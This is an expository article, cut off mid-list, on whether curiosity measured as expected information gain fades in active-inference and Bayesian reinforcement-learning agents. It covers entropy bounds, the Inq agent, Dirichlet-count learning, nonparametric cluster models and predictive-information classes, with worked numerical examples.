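# Does information gain ever run out? Curiosity in agents whose models grow and whose worlds change

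## Curiosity as expected information gain

Curiosity in artificial and biological agents is the tendency to choose an action for what it may teach and not only for its reward. Researchers formalize this by having the agent value each action for its expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the resulting observation to change its beliefs. Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, and some engineers now use it to design artificial agents. It combines expected information gain and the agent's preferences in one formula. Researchers usually expect the information gain to shrink as the agent learns, until preferences alone guide its actions. Whether it has to shrink depends on what there is to learn and how the agent learns it.

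The simplest case is a rat choosing between two arms of a T-shaped maze. One arm always holds a small reward. The other holds a large reward on some trials and nothing on the rest, and the rat does not know how often. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, simulated this choice with an active inference agent that values the small reward at 2, the large one at 4 and finding nothing at −2. The agent initially guesses that the risky arm holds the large reward half the time, which makes that arm worth 1 on average, compared with 2 for the safe arm. An agent that considered only these averages would always choose the safe arm. The simulated agent goes to the risky arm because it has almost no evidence for its guess and each visit will improve it.

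In a run of 32 trials where the risky arm's true chance of reward was 50%, the agent explored for about ten trials and then moved to the safe arm. When the chance was 75%, the agent mostly stayed with the risky arm, which was the better choice at those odds, worth 2.5 on average. The researchers then removed the credit for information about the arm's odds and made the agent's choices nearly free of randomness. That agent never discovered that the risky arm was better.

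### Measuring how far beliefs move

An agent of this kind holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 95% of cases but wrongly flags 15% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 6% probability of having the disease, because false positives from the healthy majority far outnumber true positives.

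The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a result has moved a belief. If *p* is the old belief over hypotheses *h* and *q* the new one, it is

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_h q(h)\,\ln\frac{q(h)}{p(h)}$$

Information gain is zero when the belief stays the same and positive when it changes. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and learning the outcome of a fair coin flip gives 0.69 nats, or one bit. In the medical example, a positive result raises the belief from 1% to 6%, a gain of 0.059 nats. A negative result lowers it from 1% to about 0.06%, a gain of 0.008 nats.

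A doctor deciding whether to order the test does not yet know the result, so the expected information gain is an average over both possible results. About 16% of tests come back positive and 84% negative, which gives an average of 0.016 nats. This is the mutual information between the disease and the test result. It also equals the average drop in the doctor's uncertainty, which starts at 0.056 nats, so one test removes a little over a quarter of it on average. For a single result, the information gain and the drop in uncertainty can differ. A positive result is far more informative than a negative one, but it leaves the doctor less sure than before because it raises the probability of disease from 1% to 6%, which is closer to even odds.

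### The terms of expected free energy

An active inference agent compares policies, meaning sequences of actions, by their expected free energy *G*, and favours those for which *G* is low. The fullest version comes from Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*. For one step ahead it reads, in simplified notation,

$$G = -\,I_{\text{states}} \;-\; I_{\text{parameters}} \;-\; I_{\text{structure}} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ln P(o \mid c)]$$

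Each *I* is an expected information gain, averaged over the observations the agent predicts under the policy. In the last term, *o* is an outcome and *c* represents the agent's preferences. The minus signs mean that a policy scores well when it is expected to yield much information, outcomes the agent likes, or both. The information terms make up the policy's epistemic value, and the preference term is its pragmatic value.

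States are facts about the present situation that the agent cannot see directly, such as the colour of a ball it is not looking at. In active inference, salience is the expected information gain about states. Parameters are the numbers in the agent's model that carry over from one situation to the next, such as how often the risky arm pays, and novelty is the expected information gain about them. In an example from Schwartenbeck and colleagues, whether a cup of tea has milk in it is a question about a state, and what milky tea tastes like is a question about parameters. Structure is the choice of variables and dependencies that the model contains. De Vries gives the example of a ball in flight, where the question is whether the model needs a variable for wind.

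The agent represents its preferences as probabilities, treating the outcomes it likes as outcomes it expects. The logarithm of an outcome's probability then has the role that reward has in other theories. In Friston and colleagues' task, an agent looks at three coloured balls, one at a time, and names a colour; a hidden rule determines which colour is correct. The agent's preferences are 0 nats for no feedback, 2 for "correct" and −6 for "incorrect". Only the differences matter, so a wrong answer is 8 nats worse than a right one.

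Information is also measured in nats, so the formula trades it against preferences at a fixed rate. A guess with even odds of being right averages −2 on these preferences, against 0 for staying silent, so the agent would need to expect 2 nats of information before it guessed. A single right-or-wrong answer can give it at most 0.69 nats about the rule. This conflict does not arise in the simulation because the agent has flat preferences until it settles on a rule and only then adopts the numbers above. The same work also includes the opposite case, in which an agent that knows the rule and has found the right colour keeps choosing that colour while looking at the one ball it has not yet seen, although that ball has no bearing on the answer. Looking carries no penalty, so even a small amount of useless information is enough to decide where the agent looks.

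Many papers divide *G* into risk (how far predicted outcomes depart from preferred ones) and ambiguity (how noisy the observations are, given the state). When the agent has only states to learn about and its preferences concern outcomes, this is the same quantity with its parts regrouped. The division into information and preference is slightly idealised. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) include an extra term for the mismatch between the agent's approximate beliefs and exact Bayesian ones, then drop it by assuming the mismatch is small.

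### Surprise without information

Information gain differs from surprise. An agent that is certain a coin is fair cannot predict any flip, so each one brings 0.69 nats of surprise, but there is no information gain because no flip changes what the agent believes about the coin. The table shows what a second agent, which starts out thinking every possible bias equally likely, expects from its next flip as evidence builds up. The last row shows the certain agent for comparison.

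| Evidence so far | Expected surprise (nats) | Expected information gain about the bias (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 flips, 5 heads | 0.69 | 0.040 |
| 100 flips, 50 heads | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| Certainty that the coin is fair | 0.69 | 0 |

Every row predicts heads with probability one half, but the rows differ in how much of the uncertainty is reducible, meaning that further observation could remove it, and how much is noise. Schwartenbeck and colleagues explain how this difference affects behaviour. An agent that is sure the risky arm gives a reward half the time will tend to avoid it, depending on its attitude to risk, while an agent that is only guessing one half has a reason to try it. An agent rewarded for surprise itself could flip coins forever, but an agent that seeks information gain will keep exploring only if there is always more it can learn.

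### Why curiosity should fade

The coin table is a small example of the usual expectation that information gain shrinks as an agent learns. In the standard discrete form of active inference, the agent counts how often each state has occurred with each outcome, and learns by adding to these counts. Friston and colleagues give the novelty of visiting a state as roughly one divided by twice its total count, so a state with a count of 10 offers about 0.05 nats and a state with a count of 100 about 0.005. Because novelty falls as the counts rise, they suggest multiplying the counts by a large number, such as 512, once the agent has settled on a rule, to suppress any remaining novelty-seeking.

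Schwartenbeck and colleagues write that when an agent has no uncertainty left, "there can be no further information gain", and preferences dominate its choices. The same expectation holds in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under assumptions it describes as mild, that a reward for information gain tends to zero as the agent's beliefs about its environment concentrate. The paper presents this as an advantage, since the reward drives exploration early on and then fades.

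An agent can stop exploring well before information gain reaches zero, because its preferences compete with that gain. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares agents on a simulated diagnosis task in which each test is right 75% of the time. Agents that minimised expected free energy mostly stopped testing and committed to an answer after 8 to 12 steps, when the little they could still learn was no longer worth the delay. An agent driven by information gain alone kept testing well after it had reached high confidence.

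This matters because the preferences usually stay fixed. Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent's basic preferences as built in and unchangeable by experience, and compare them to the human body's need for a temperature near 37 °C. If the information terms fade while the preference term stays the same, the agent's long-run behavior is easy to predict. It finds its preferred states and stays close to them. Anyone who wants to argue that such an agent is safe would like to rely on this prediction.

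The evidence for this picture comes mostly from small tasks that leave the agent little to find out, and one early simulation contains an exception. Schwartenbeck and colleagues built a second maze in which the risky arm gives a reward either 75% or 25% of the time and a cue shows which. When the odds stayed the same and the agent could carry its belief about them from one trial to the next, it stopped consulting the cue about a third of the way through. When the odds changed at random on every trial, each trial brought a new fact to find out, so salience did not fade and the agent went to the cue first nearly every time, with no decline over the 32 trials.

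The expectation that curiosity fades leans on four conditions.

- **A limited stock of hypotheses.** The agent of Friston and colleagues chooses among 81 candidate rules and can eventually discard all but one. They reached that number by imposing constraints on what may count as a rule. On the loosest definition they consider, the same task admits 2 to the power of 432 rules.
- **A fixed model.** Schwartenbeck and colleagues gave their agent the right set of states and possible observations from the start. Da Costa and colleagues describe agents that can instead bring a spare state into use when they meet something unfamiliar, such as a first cat after a life among birds. A new state starts with low counts, and low counts mean high novelty.
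- **An unchanging world.** Because learning only ever adds to the counts, the agent's confidence can only grow. Da Costa and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the environment stays "relatively constant". If the environment changes, the agent may expect to learn almost nothing at the very moment when it has a great deal to learn.
- **Enough memory.** *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) places an agent at a junction between a gate, whose workings it has to learn, and an informative cue. The agent probes the gate first, and turns to the cue as its error about the gate falls from 0.83 to 0.18. A comparison agent, whose learned beliefs the experimenters reset on each trial, "keeps probing indefinitely".

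## What it means for information gain to run out

An agent's information gain per step can shrink towards zero while its total grows without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … behaves this way, whereas 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65. Saying that information gain "runs out" could therefore mean that the total is finite, or only that late steps add almost nothing.

We can make the difference exact by assuming that an agent always takes its most informative action and considering the gain it expects from that action at each step.

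| Regime | Total gain over an unlimited future | Gain per step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Finite | Tends to zero | Which of eight boxes holds a prize |
| Fading | Infinite | Tends to zero | The exact bias of a coin |
| Persistent | Infinite | Stays above some positive level for ever | The current bias of a coin that keeps changing |

The information gain per observation can fade at very different speeds. For a coin, the total gain grows like the logarithm of the number of flips, while for some models with no fixed size it grows much faster, like a power of the number of observations.

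Some worlds fit none of the rows because new information arrives in bursts. If a new yes-or-no fact appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent can gain 0.69 nats at each of those steps and nothing in between. Its gain per step never settles at zero, but the average gain per step approaches zero over a long run.

### The answer depends on the target

In the three-ball task of Friston and colleagues, whether information gain runs out depends on what the information is about. The hidden rule stays the same throughout, and the agent starts with 81 equally likely candidates, so it can learn at most ln 81, or 4.39 nats, about the rule. But each ball gets a new random colour, out of three possible colours, on every trial, so the agent can gain up to 3 × ln 3, or 3.30 nats, per trial by looking at the balls. Over two trials, that is already more than the agent can ever learn about the rule,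 and over 64 trials it adds up to 211 nats.

In one run, the agent settled on a rule at trial 18, when it judged that rule about nine million times as likely as all the others combined. At those odds, the agent had less than three millionths of a nat left to learn about the rule. The colours were still as informative in trial 19 as in trial 1.

The agent also estimates how likely each kind of feedback is. More observations always sharpen these estimates a little, so until the agent commits to a rule, its gain about them fades over time but the total grows without limit. The same agent therefore has bounded gain about the rule, fading gain about the feedback probabilities and persistent gain per trial about the colours. Whether its curiosity will end depends on which of these targets is meant.

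### Why finite uncertainty puts a ceiling on the total

Suppose that a prize is in one of eight boxes and the agent considers each box equally likely. Entropy measures its uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Ent} = \sum_h p(h)\,\ln\frac{1}{p(h)}$$

For eight equally likely boxes this is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. An agent that may ask any yes-or-no question does best by halving the number of possible boxes each time. It gains about 0.69 nats from each of three questions, 2.08 in all, and then knows the answer.

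An agent that can open only one box at a time learns more slowly. The first box gives 0.38 nats on average. If the boxes keep turning out empty, each new one gives more information than the last, up to 0.69 nats for the seventh, when only two boxes remain. But the agent often finds the prize earlier and then has nothing left to learn. Allowing for that chance, the seven openings give an average of 0.38, 0.36, 0.34, 0.31, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.17 nats, which again add up to 2.08.

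No method of exploring can do better, for the following reasons.

1. The expected gain at each step is the mutual information between the true hypothesis and the next observation, given the history so far.
2. By the chain rule of information theory, these amounts add up to the mutual information between the true hypothesis and the whole history.
3. That quantity equals the entropy the agent starts with minus the entropy it expects to have left at the end.
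4. The entropy of a list of separate hypotheses is never negative, so the total cannot exceed the entropy at the start.

In symbols, with *H* for the true hypothesis and *O* for the observations,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(H; O_t \mid \text{history}) = I(H; O_1,\dots,O_T) = \mathrm{Ent}(H) - \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Ent}(H \mid O_1,\dots,O_T)] \le \mathrm{Ent}(H)$$

The bound holds for every *T*, and so for an unlimited future. It also holds when observations are noisy. An agent that can only see into the boxes through frosted glass may never become certain, and its gain may never reach exactly zero, but its expected total still cannot exceed 2.08 nats. The finite total also limits how often exploring can be very informative. An agent that always takes the most informative action should expect at most 208 steps with an expected gain of 0.01 nats or more.

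In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) derive the second step from the definition of the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the fact that a Bayesian agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it may hold later. They stress that gains add up only on average. For example, an agent might have two equally likely hypotheses and a test that is right 90% of the time. A positive result moves its belief from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.37 nats. A negative result on a second test moves it back to 50%, a gain of 0.51 nats. The gains sum to 0.88 nats, more than the 0.69 the agent had to learn, even though its belief is back where it started. Sun and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of 1,000 samples, where the sum of the individual gains rose steadily while the distance between the agent's current and original beliefs went up and down.

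The bound also applies to the agent's own average over all the worlds it thinks possible, and the agent may gain more than that in the actual world. If it gave the true hypothesis a prior probability *w*, the true world's total has weight *w* in the average, so that total can be at most the entropy divided by *w*. For the eight boxes, this limit is 8 × 2.08, or 16.6 nats. The limit is guaranteed only if the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one.

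### Gain on offer and gain collected

The entropy bound limits how much information an agent collects, but an agent that stops exploring can leave some information uncollected forever. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming and spreads the other 1/2 over all possible steps, with most of it on early ones. Its only objective is reward, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

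At the start, a plan that tries the risky action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for a plan that never does. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward. The agent now believes there is a 102 in 103 chance that the risky action will never give a reward. Another try is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent never tries the risky action again.

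The agent's initial beliefs have an entropy of about 1.7 nats, so its total gain is bounded. But after the agent stops trying, there is still information to gain, because the longer it waits, the more likely it is that the payments have begun since its last try, up to a limit of 1 in 103. By step 1,000, a single try would bring about 0.05 nats on average, and this expected gain stays at least that high at every later step while the agent waits. If the agent kept trying instead, the available gain would shrink as the agent collected it. A fall in exploration is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned what there is to learn.

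### Exploring for ever, ever more rarely

"Never stops exploring" has a similar ambiguity. The table compares agents that explore at random, with different chances of exploring at step *t*.

| Chance of exploring at step *t* | Expected explorations in the first thousand steps | In the first million | In the first billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1/*t* | 7.5 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
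| 1/*t*² | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The agent in the first row explores at a steady rate. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* explores infinitely often, because the expected number of explorations grows without limit, but it explores only about seven times between step one million and step one billion. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t*² eventually stops for good. Someone who watched the last two agents for a few million steps would have trouble telling them apart.

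Exploring infinitely often is not always enough to find everything out. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* may miss parts of its environment that appear very rarely. If some fact is visible only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent should expect to observe it only twice, even over an unlimited future. A schedule that declines more slowly does not solve the problem, since even rarer events are possible. An agent can avoid the problem by tying its exploration to what it expects to learn.

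### An agent for every computable world

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), a theoretical agent built on that principle. Its hypotheses include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, even those that change over time or never return to the same state. Inq's total information gain is still finite because of how it spreads its initial belief across these hypotheses.

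Inq gives an environment *ν* a prior probability proportional to

$$2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$$

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, and *ε* is a small positive number. Simple environments start out more probable than complicated ones. There are at most 2^*k* programs of *k* bits, so together they contribute on the order of *k* × 2^(−*εk*) to the entropy. These contributions shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

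At each step Inq considers plans, called "expeditions", of one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and finds the one of each length with the highest expected information gain. It needs the longer plans because a step that reveals nothing may lead to one that reveals a lot. It follows an expedition with probability proportional to the expected gain, up to a cap that is lower for long expeditions. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best for reward.

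The entropy bound then implies that exploration becomes rare. The proof is shortest for one-step expeditions. Let *g* be the expected information gain from an expedition, and let *ρ* be the probability that Inq undertakes it, where *ρ* ≤ *ηg* for a constant *η*.

- Inq expects to collect at least *ρ* × *g* at that step, because it takes the most informative action with probability *ρ*.
- Since *g* is at least *ρ*/*η*, this amount is at least *ρ*²/*η*.
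- The total it expects to collect cannot exceed the entropy of its prior.

It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \rho_t^2\right] \le \eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$$

where *w* is the prior. A sum of squares can stay finite only if *ρ* tends to zero. Dividing the bound by the prior probability of the true environment, as with the boxes, extends the result to the actual world. On an expedition of *m* steps Inq has to decide afresh at every step to carry on, which replaces the square in the argument with the power *m* + 1.

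An agent can keep exploring forever even if its total information gain is bounded. An exploration probability of 1/*t* satisfies the inequality in the proof, since the squares of 1/*t* add up to about 1.64, yet it leads to infinitely many explorations. In a 2020 paper, the same researchers prove that Inq does keep exploring. In any situation that recurs without end, it tries every computable course of action infinitely often, which is a serious danger in a world where some mistakes are permanent. A safety argument based on the entropy bound can therefore show only that exploration becomes rare.

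Because Inq explores this way, its expected reward in any computable environment approaches, with probability 1, the best that a fully informed agent could achieve from the same position. Cohen and colleagues prove this assuming that Inq does not become more and more farsighted over time. No computer can run Inq in full, so they tested an approximation in small simulated mazes. It did about as well as BayesExp, an earlier curious agent. In the larger mazes, of 20 by 20 cells, it beat Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true.

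#### The knowledge-seeking agent behind Inq

Inq's way of exploring comes from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. Their agent seeks no reward, only as much information as possible about which environment it is in. It works with any countable list of hypotheses, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take, and it does not treat noise as information. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) connects this agent to active inference by treating its beliefs about environments as beliefs about a model's parameters.

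What counts as noise depends on the target here too. Once a knowledge-seeking agent understood the three-ball task, it would treat the new colours in each trial as noise, because it could learn nothing more from them about how the task works. Friston and colleagues' agent looks at the balls because it also values information about the current state.

#### What fails when the entropy is infinite

If the prior's entropy is infinite, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite and the proof no longer shows that exploration declines. Information gain can still run out, though. Suppose an agent is trying to identify a whole number *n* ≥ 2, and gives each number a probability proportional to 1/(*n* (ln *n*)²). These probabilities have a finite sum, but the entropy is infinite. The agent asks whether the number is 2, then whether it is 3, and so on. Its expected total gain is infinite, but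 whatever the number is, the agent reaches it after finitely many questions. By then it has gained a finite amount of information and has nothing left to learn.

Infinite entropy can also make planning impossible. If an action would fully reveal the number, its expected information gain is infinite, so an agent with two such actions could not tell which was better.

### Why learning a single number never finishes

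Most agents in active inference learn probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The entropy bound requires a list of separate hypotheses, so it does not cover this continuous range of values.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare two versions of a knowledge-seeking agent in a simulated maze of 10 by 10 tiles. The first knew everything except which tile held a reward dispenser, so it could learn at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. After finding the dispenser, it had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. The second was unsure what every tile held and kept separate counts for each. It walked past the dispenser and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited.

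Counts like these define a Dirichlet distribution, the standard way to represent beliefs about the probabilities of *K* possible outcomes. Let *a* be the count for one outcome and *n* the total count over all outcomes. Friston and colleagues give the exact information gain from observing that outcome once more:

$$W = \frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n} + \ln\frac{n}{a} + \psi(a) - \psi(n)$$

The symbol *ψ* stands for the digamma function, which for large *x* is close to ln *x* − 1/(2*x*). Substituting this makes the logarithms cancel and leaves

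$$W \approx \frac{1}{2a} - \frac{1}{2n}$$

A rare outcome has a small count and teaches the agent more when it occurs. To find the expected gain, weight each outcome's gain by its predicted probability, *a*/*n*. In the first term the *a* cancels, so each of the *K* outcomes contributes 1/(2*n*). The second term takes away 1/(2*n*) once. This gives

$$\text{expected gain} \approx \frac{K-1}{2n}, \qquad \text{total after } n \text{ observations} \approx \frac{K-1}{2}\,\ln n$$

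The rule of thumb that novelty, or expected information gain, is one divided by twice the total count applies when there are two outcomes. With three outcomes and the same total count, the expected gain is twice as large.

The earlier coin-flipping agent, which thinks every bias equally likely, starts with a count of 1 for heads and 1 for tails. For its first flip, the exact formula gives ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats. The next table extends the earlier one and adds the agent's running total. Its middle column assumes that half the flips so far were heads, and its last column averages over all the biases the agent thought possible at the start.

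| Flips so far | Expected gain from the next flip (nats) | Expected total so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 3.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 6.49 |

After about 145 flips, the total information gain passes 2.08 nats, the most that an agent that considers only eight equally likely biases could ever learn. It keeps growing by about 1.15 nats with each tenfold increase in flips, because a bias has infinitely many decimal places. Each further digit adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and takes about 100 times as many flips as the digit before, because the error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips.

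Information gain takes longer to fade when the model is larger. The three-ball task has 432 combinations of colours, gaze and choice. If an agent treated the feedback for each combination as a separate unknown with three possible outcomes, and visited all of them equally often, its expected gain after *t* steps would be about 432/*t*. It would need about 86,000 steps to bring the gain down to 0.005 nats, the level for a coin after 100 flips. The gain falls in proportion to 1/*t* in both cases, but an agent with a big enough table of counts could stay curious for as long as it is in use.

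Sun and colleagues note that an agent planning over an unlimited future cannot just add up its expected gains, because even a single coin makes the sum infinite. They fix this by discounting later gains. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, then after a million flips of the coin, the discounted gain from all future flips totals at most 0.00005 nats. Discounting fails when the available gain grows too fast, as in their example of a world that keeps opening new slot machines with more and more possible outcomes.

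Infinite total information gain is common, since any agent that estimates a fixed probability from counts has it. It does little to keep such an agent exploring, because the agent bases each choice on what it expects to learn from the next few observations. If the agent flipped the coin only while it expected to gain at least 0.01 nats per flip, it would stop after about 50 flips. It would have gained a little over 1.5 nats by then, with an unlimited amount still to learn.

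## Models with no fixed size

A coin has one unknown bias, and a table of 432 combinations has a fixed number of entries. An agent in a less familiar environment may not know how many unknowns there are. Bayesian nonparametrics is the branch of statistics that deals with this case. Despite the name, its models have parameters, but the number in use can grow without limit as data arrive. An agent with such a model never runs out of things to estimate, but its information gain usually still fades if the source of the data stays fixed, though more slowly than with a model of fixed size.

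### Clusters that keep appearing

Suppose a naturalist catches beetles on an island, one at a time, without knowing how many species live there. The Chinese restaurant process is a rule for predicting the next catch. Its name comes from a picture of customers who enter a restaurant with unlimited tables and tend to join the crowded ones. Each table represents a cluster, which here is a species. After *n* beetles, of which *n_k* belong to species *k*, the rule gives

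$$P(\text{species } k) = \frac{n_k}{\alpha+n}, \qquad P(\text{new species}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}$$

The positive number *α* sets how readily new clusters appear. These are the predictions of a Bayesian whose prior is a Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet distribution to infinitely many outcomes.

With *α* = 1, the expected number of species after *n* catches is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is about 5.2 after 100 catches, 9.8 after 10,000 and 14.4 after a million. For other values of *α*, the number grows roughly like *α* ln *n*, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) explains.

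The Pitman-Yor process adds a second number, the discount *d*, which is at least 0 and less than 1. If the naturalist has found *C* species so far, the chance of a new one is

$$P(\text{new species}) = \frac{\alpha + dC}{\alpha+n}$$

Now each species found makes further species more likely. The number of species found in *n* catches grows like *n* to the power *d*, a rate given for clusters in *The Kernel Pitman-Yor Process* (2012). With *α* = 1 and *d* = 1/2, the expected number is about 21 after 100 catches, 224 after 10,000 and 2,255 after a million.

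According to *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws* (2011), the Pitman-Yor process follows both of the standard power laws for clusters, while the Dirichlet process follows neither. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) nonetheless describes the Dirichlet process as producing power-law cluster sizes because large clusters attract more members.

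### How much the next observation teaches

The naturalist can treat the species' frequencies as a Dirichlet distribution with one count for each species caught and one more for all the species not yet caught. The approximation for learning from counts then applies, with *C* + 1 possible outcomes:

$$\text{expected gain} \approx \frac{C}{2n}$$

For a coin, the numerator of this fraction stays at 1. Here it grows, which keeps the gain higher than it would otherwise be, but the denominator grows faster. The table shows how much information about the frequencies the next catch is expected to provide, averaged over all the islands the naturalist thought possible at the start. Both processes have *α* = 1, and the Pitman-Yor discount is 1/2.

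| Observations so far | Coin (nats) | Dirichlet process (nats) | Pitman-Yor process (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00047 | 0.0094 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.000007 | 0.00095 |

The coin, the Dirichlet process and the Pitman-Yor process are all cases of fading gain. After a million observations, the total information gain is about 6.5 nats for the coin, 49 for the Dirichlet process and 1,900 for the Pitman-Yor process. The Dirichlet process total grows like a quarter of (ln *n*)², and the Pitman-Yor total grows like the square root of *n*.

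The cut-off of 0.01 nats that stopped the coin-flipping agent after about 50 flips would stop an agent using the Dirichlet process after about 290 observations, and one using the Pitman-Yor process after about 8,800. A higher discount slows the decline much further. When *d* is 0.9, the gain falls roughly as *n* to the power −0.1, so it takes ten billion times as many observations to cut the gain to a tenth. The gain still approaches zero, but too slowly for anyone to observe.

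Clusters usually have unknown properties, such as the average length of each species. If each cluster has *p* such parameters, a catch from a cluster of size *n_k* gives about *p*/(2*n_k*) nats of information about them. Catches from large clusters give less information but are more common, and the two effects cancel. The average gain per catch from these parameters is *p* × *C*/(2*n*), so they multiply the total gain without changing how fast it falls.

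### Growth uncovers uncertainty that was already there

In a coherent nonparametric model, the prior includes every later component from the beginning, so discovering a new species does not give a naturalist who uses such a model something new to be curious about. *General Bayesian inference schemes in infinite mixture models* (2017) explains that an infinite mixture model puts all of its prior probability on an infinite total number of components. Any finite set of data occupies only some of them.

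After 100 beetles, a naturalist with *α* = 1 already expects about nine more species by the millionth catch and gives a probability of 1 in 101 that the next beetle belongs to a new species. If it does, the catch reduces uncertainty that the count for uncaught species already represented.

The chain rule therefore still works. The expected gains add up to the information that the whole record gives about one infinite list of frequencies. The data reach more of this list over time, but the list itself never gets longer. The chain rule no longer accounts for an agent's gains if the agent adds a component to which its prior gave zero probability.

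### Three classes of predictive information

Adding clusters is only one way for a model to grow. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby found a more general classification that does not depend on any particular model. They study predictive information, the mutual information between the past and the future of a data stream.

Their illustration uses three simulated chains of a billion spins. Each spin points up or down and tends to align with others, and the coupling is the strength of that tendency.

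- In the first chain only neighbours interact, and the coupling is the same everywhere.
- In the second, only neighbours interact, but the researchers drew a new random coupling every 400,000 spins.
- In the third they also redrew the couplings every 400,000 spins, but distant spins interact too, with couplings that tend to weaken with distance.

Bialek and colleagues measured the entropy of short stretches of each chain. In all three, it grew almost in proportion to the length of the stretch, so the chains looked much alike. After they subtracted the proportional part, the remainder was constant for the first chain, grew like a logarithm of the length for the second and grew like a power of the length for the third. In the first chain, predicting the next spin requires only the current one. In the second, a longer stretch gives a better estimate of the local coupling. In the third, a longer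 stretch also reveals weaker and more distant couplings, so the number of couplings to estimate keeps growing.

| Predictive information | Growth with *n* observations | Gain per observation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Levels off | Tends to zero, with a finite total | The phase of a repeating signal |
| Logarithmic | (*K*/2) ln *n* | About *K*/(2*n*) | A model with *K* parameters |
| Power law | *n* to a power *ν* below 1 | Falls like *n* to the power *ν* − 1 | A smooth curve of unknown shape |

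The third column applies when the source has a fixed but unknown rule. Predictive information about an unlimited future then equals all the information the data have provided about the rule, and each observation increases it by the information gain. This equality fails when the state changes. An agent tracking a moving object can gain information at every step while its predictive information stays finite, because what it learned earlier goes out of date.

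The Dirichlet process falls between the last two classes, since the square of a logarithm outgrows any logarithm but no power.

#### Learning a smooth curve

Bialek and colleagues work out one power-law case in full. An agent sees numbers drawn from an unknown distribution over a range of length *L*, and assumes only that the distribution is smooth on a scale *l*. Its best estimate behaves roughly like a histogram whose bins get narrower as data arrive. The predictive information is about

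$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{nL}{l}} \text{ nats}$$

or half a nat per bin. If the range is 100 times the smoothness scale, then 10,000 observations support about 1,000 bins and give 500 nats. The next observation adds about 0.025 nats. After a million observations there are about 10,000 bins, and the next observation adds 0.0025 nats.

If the number of bins *K* grows like a power of *n*, adding up *K*/(2*n*) step by step gives a total that grows like the same power, without a logarithm. Putting the growing *K* into the formula (*K*/2) ln *n* would overestimate the total, because the formula assumes that every parameter has been there from the first observation, and there has been less time to estimate the recent bins.

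If the number of bins grew in proportion to the data, each bin would always hold the same number of observations and the agent would never learn the shape of the curve. Bialek and colleagues conclude that the growth of predictive information approaches a straight line just as learning becomes impossible. Real data may fall in the range just below that limit. In a shorter paper, *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby suggest that written language belongs to the power-law class, because a reader picks up spelling, then grammar, then the subject of the whole text. They cite several numerical studies that found power laws in large bodies of text.

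### Why the total must grow more slowly than time

The classification does not include predictive information that grows in proportion to time. Bialek and colleagues rule out such growth for stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. *S*(*T*) denotes the entropy of *T* observations.

1. The information that a past of length *T* gives about a future of length *T′* is *S*(*T*) + *S*(*T′*) − *S*(*T* + *T′*).
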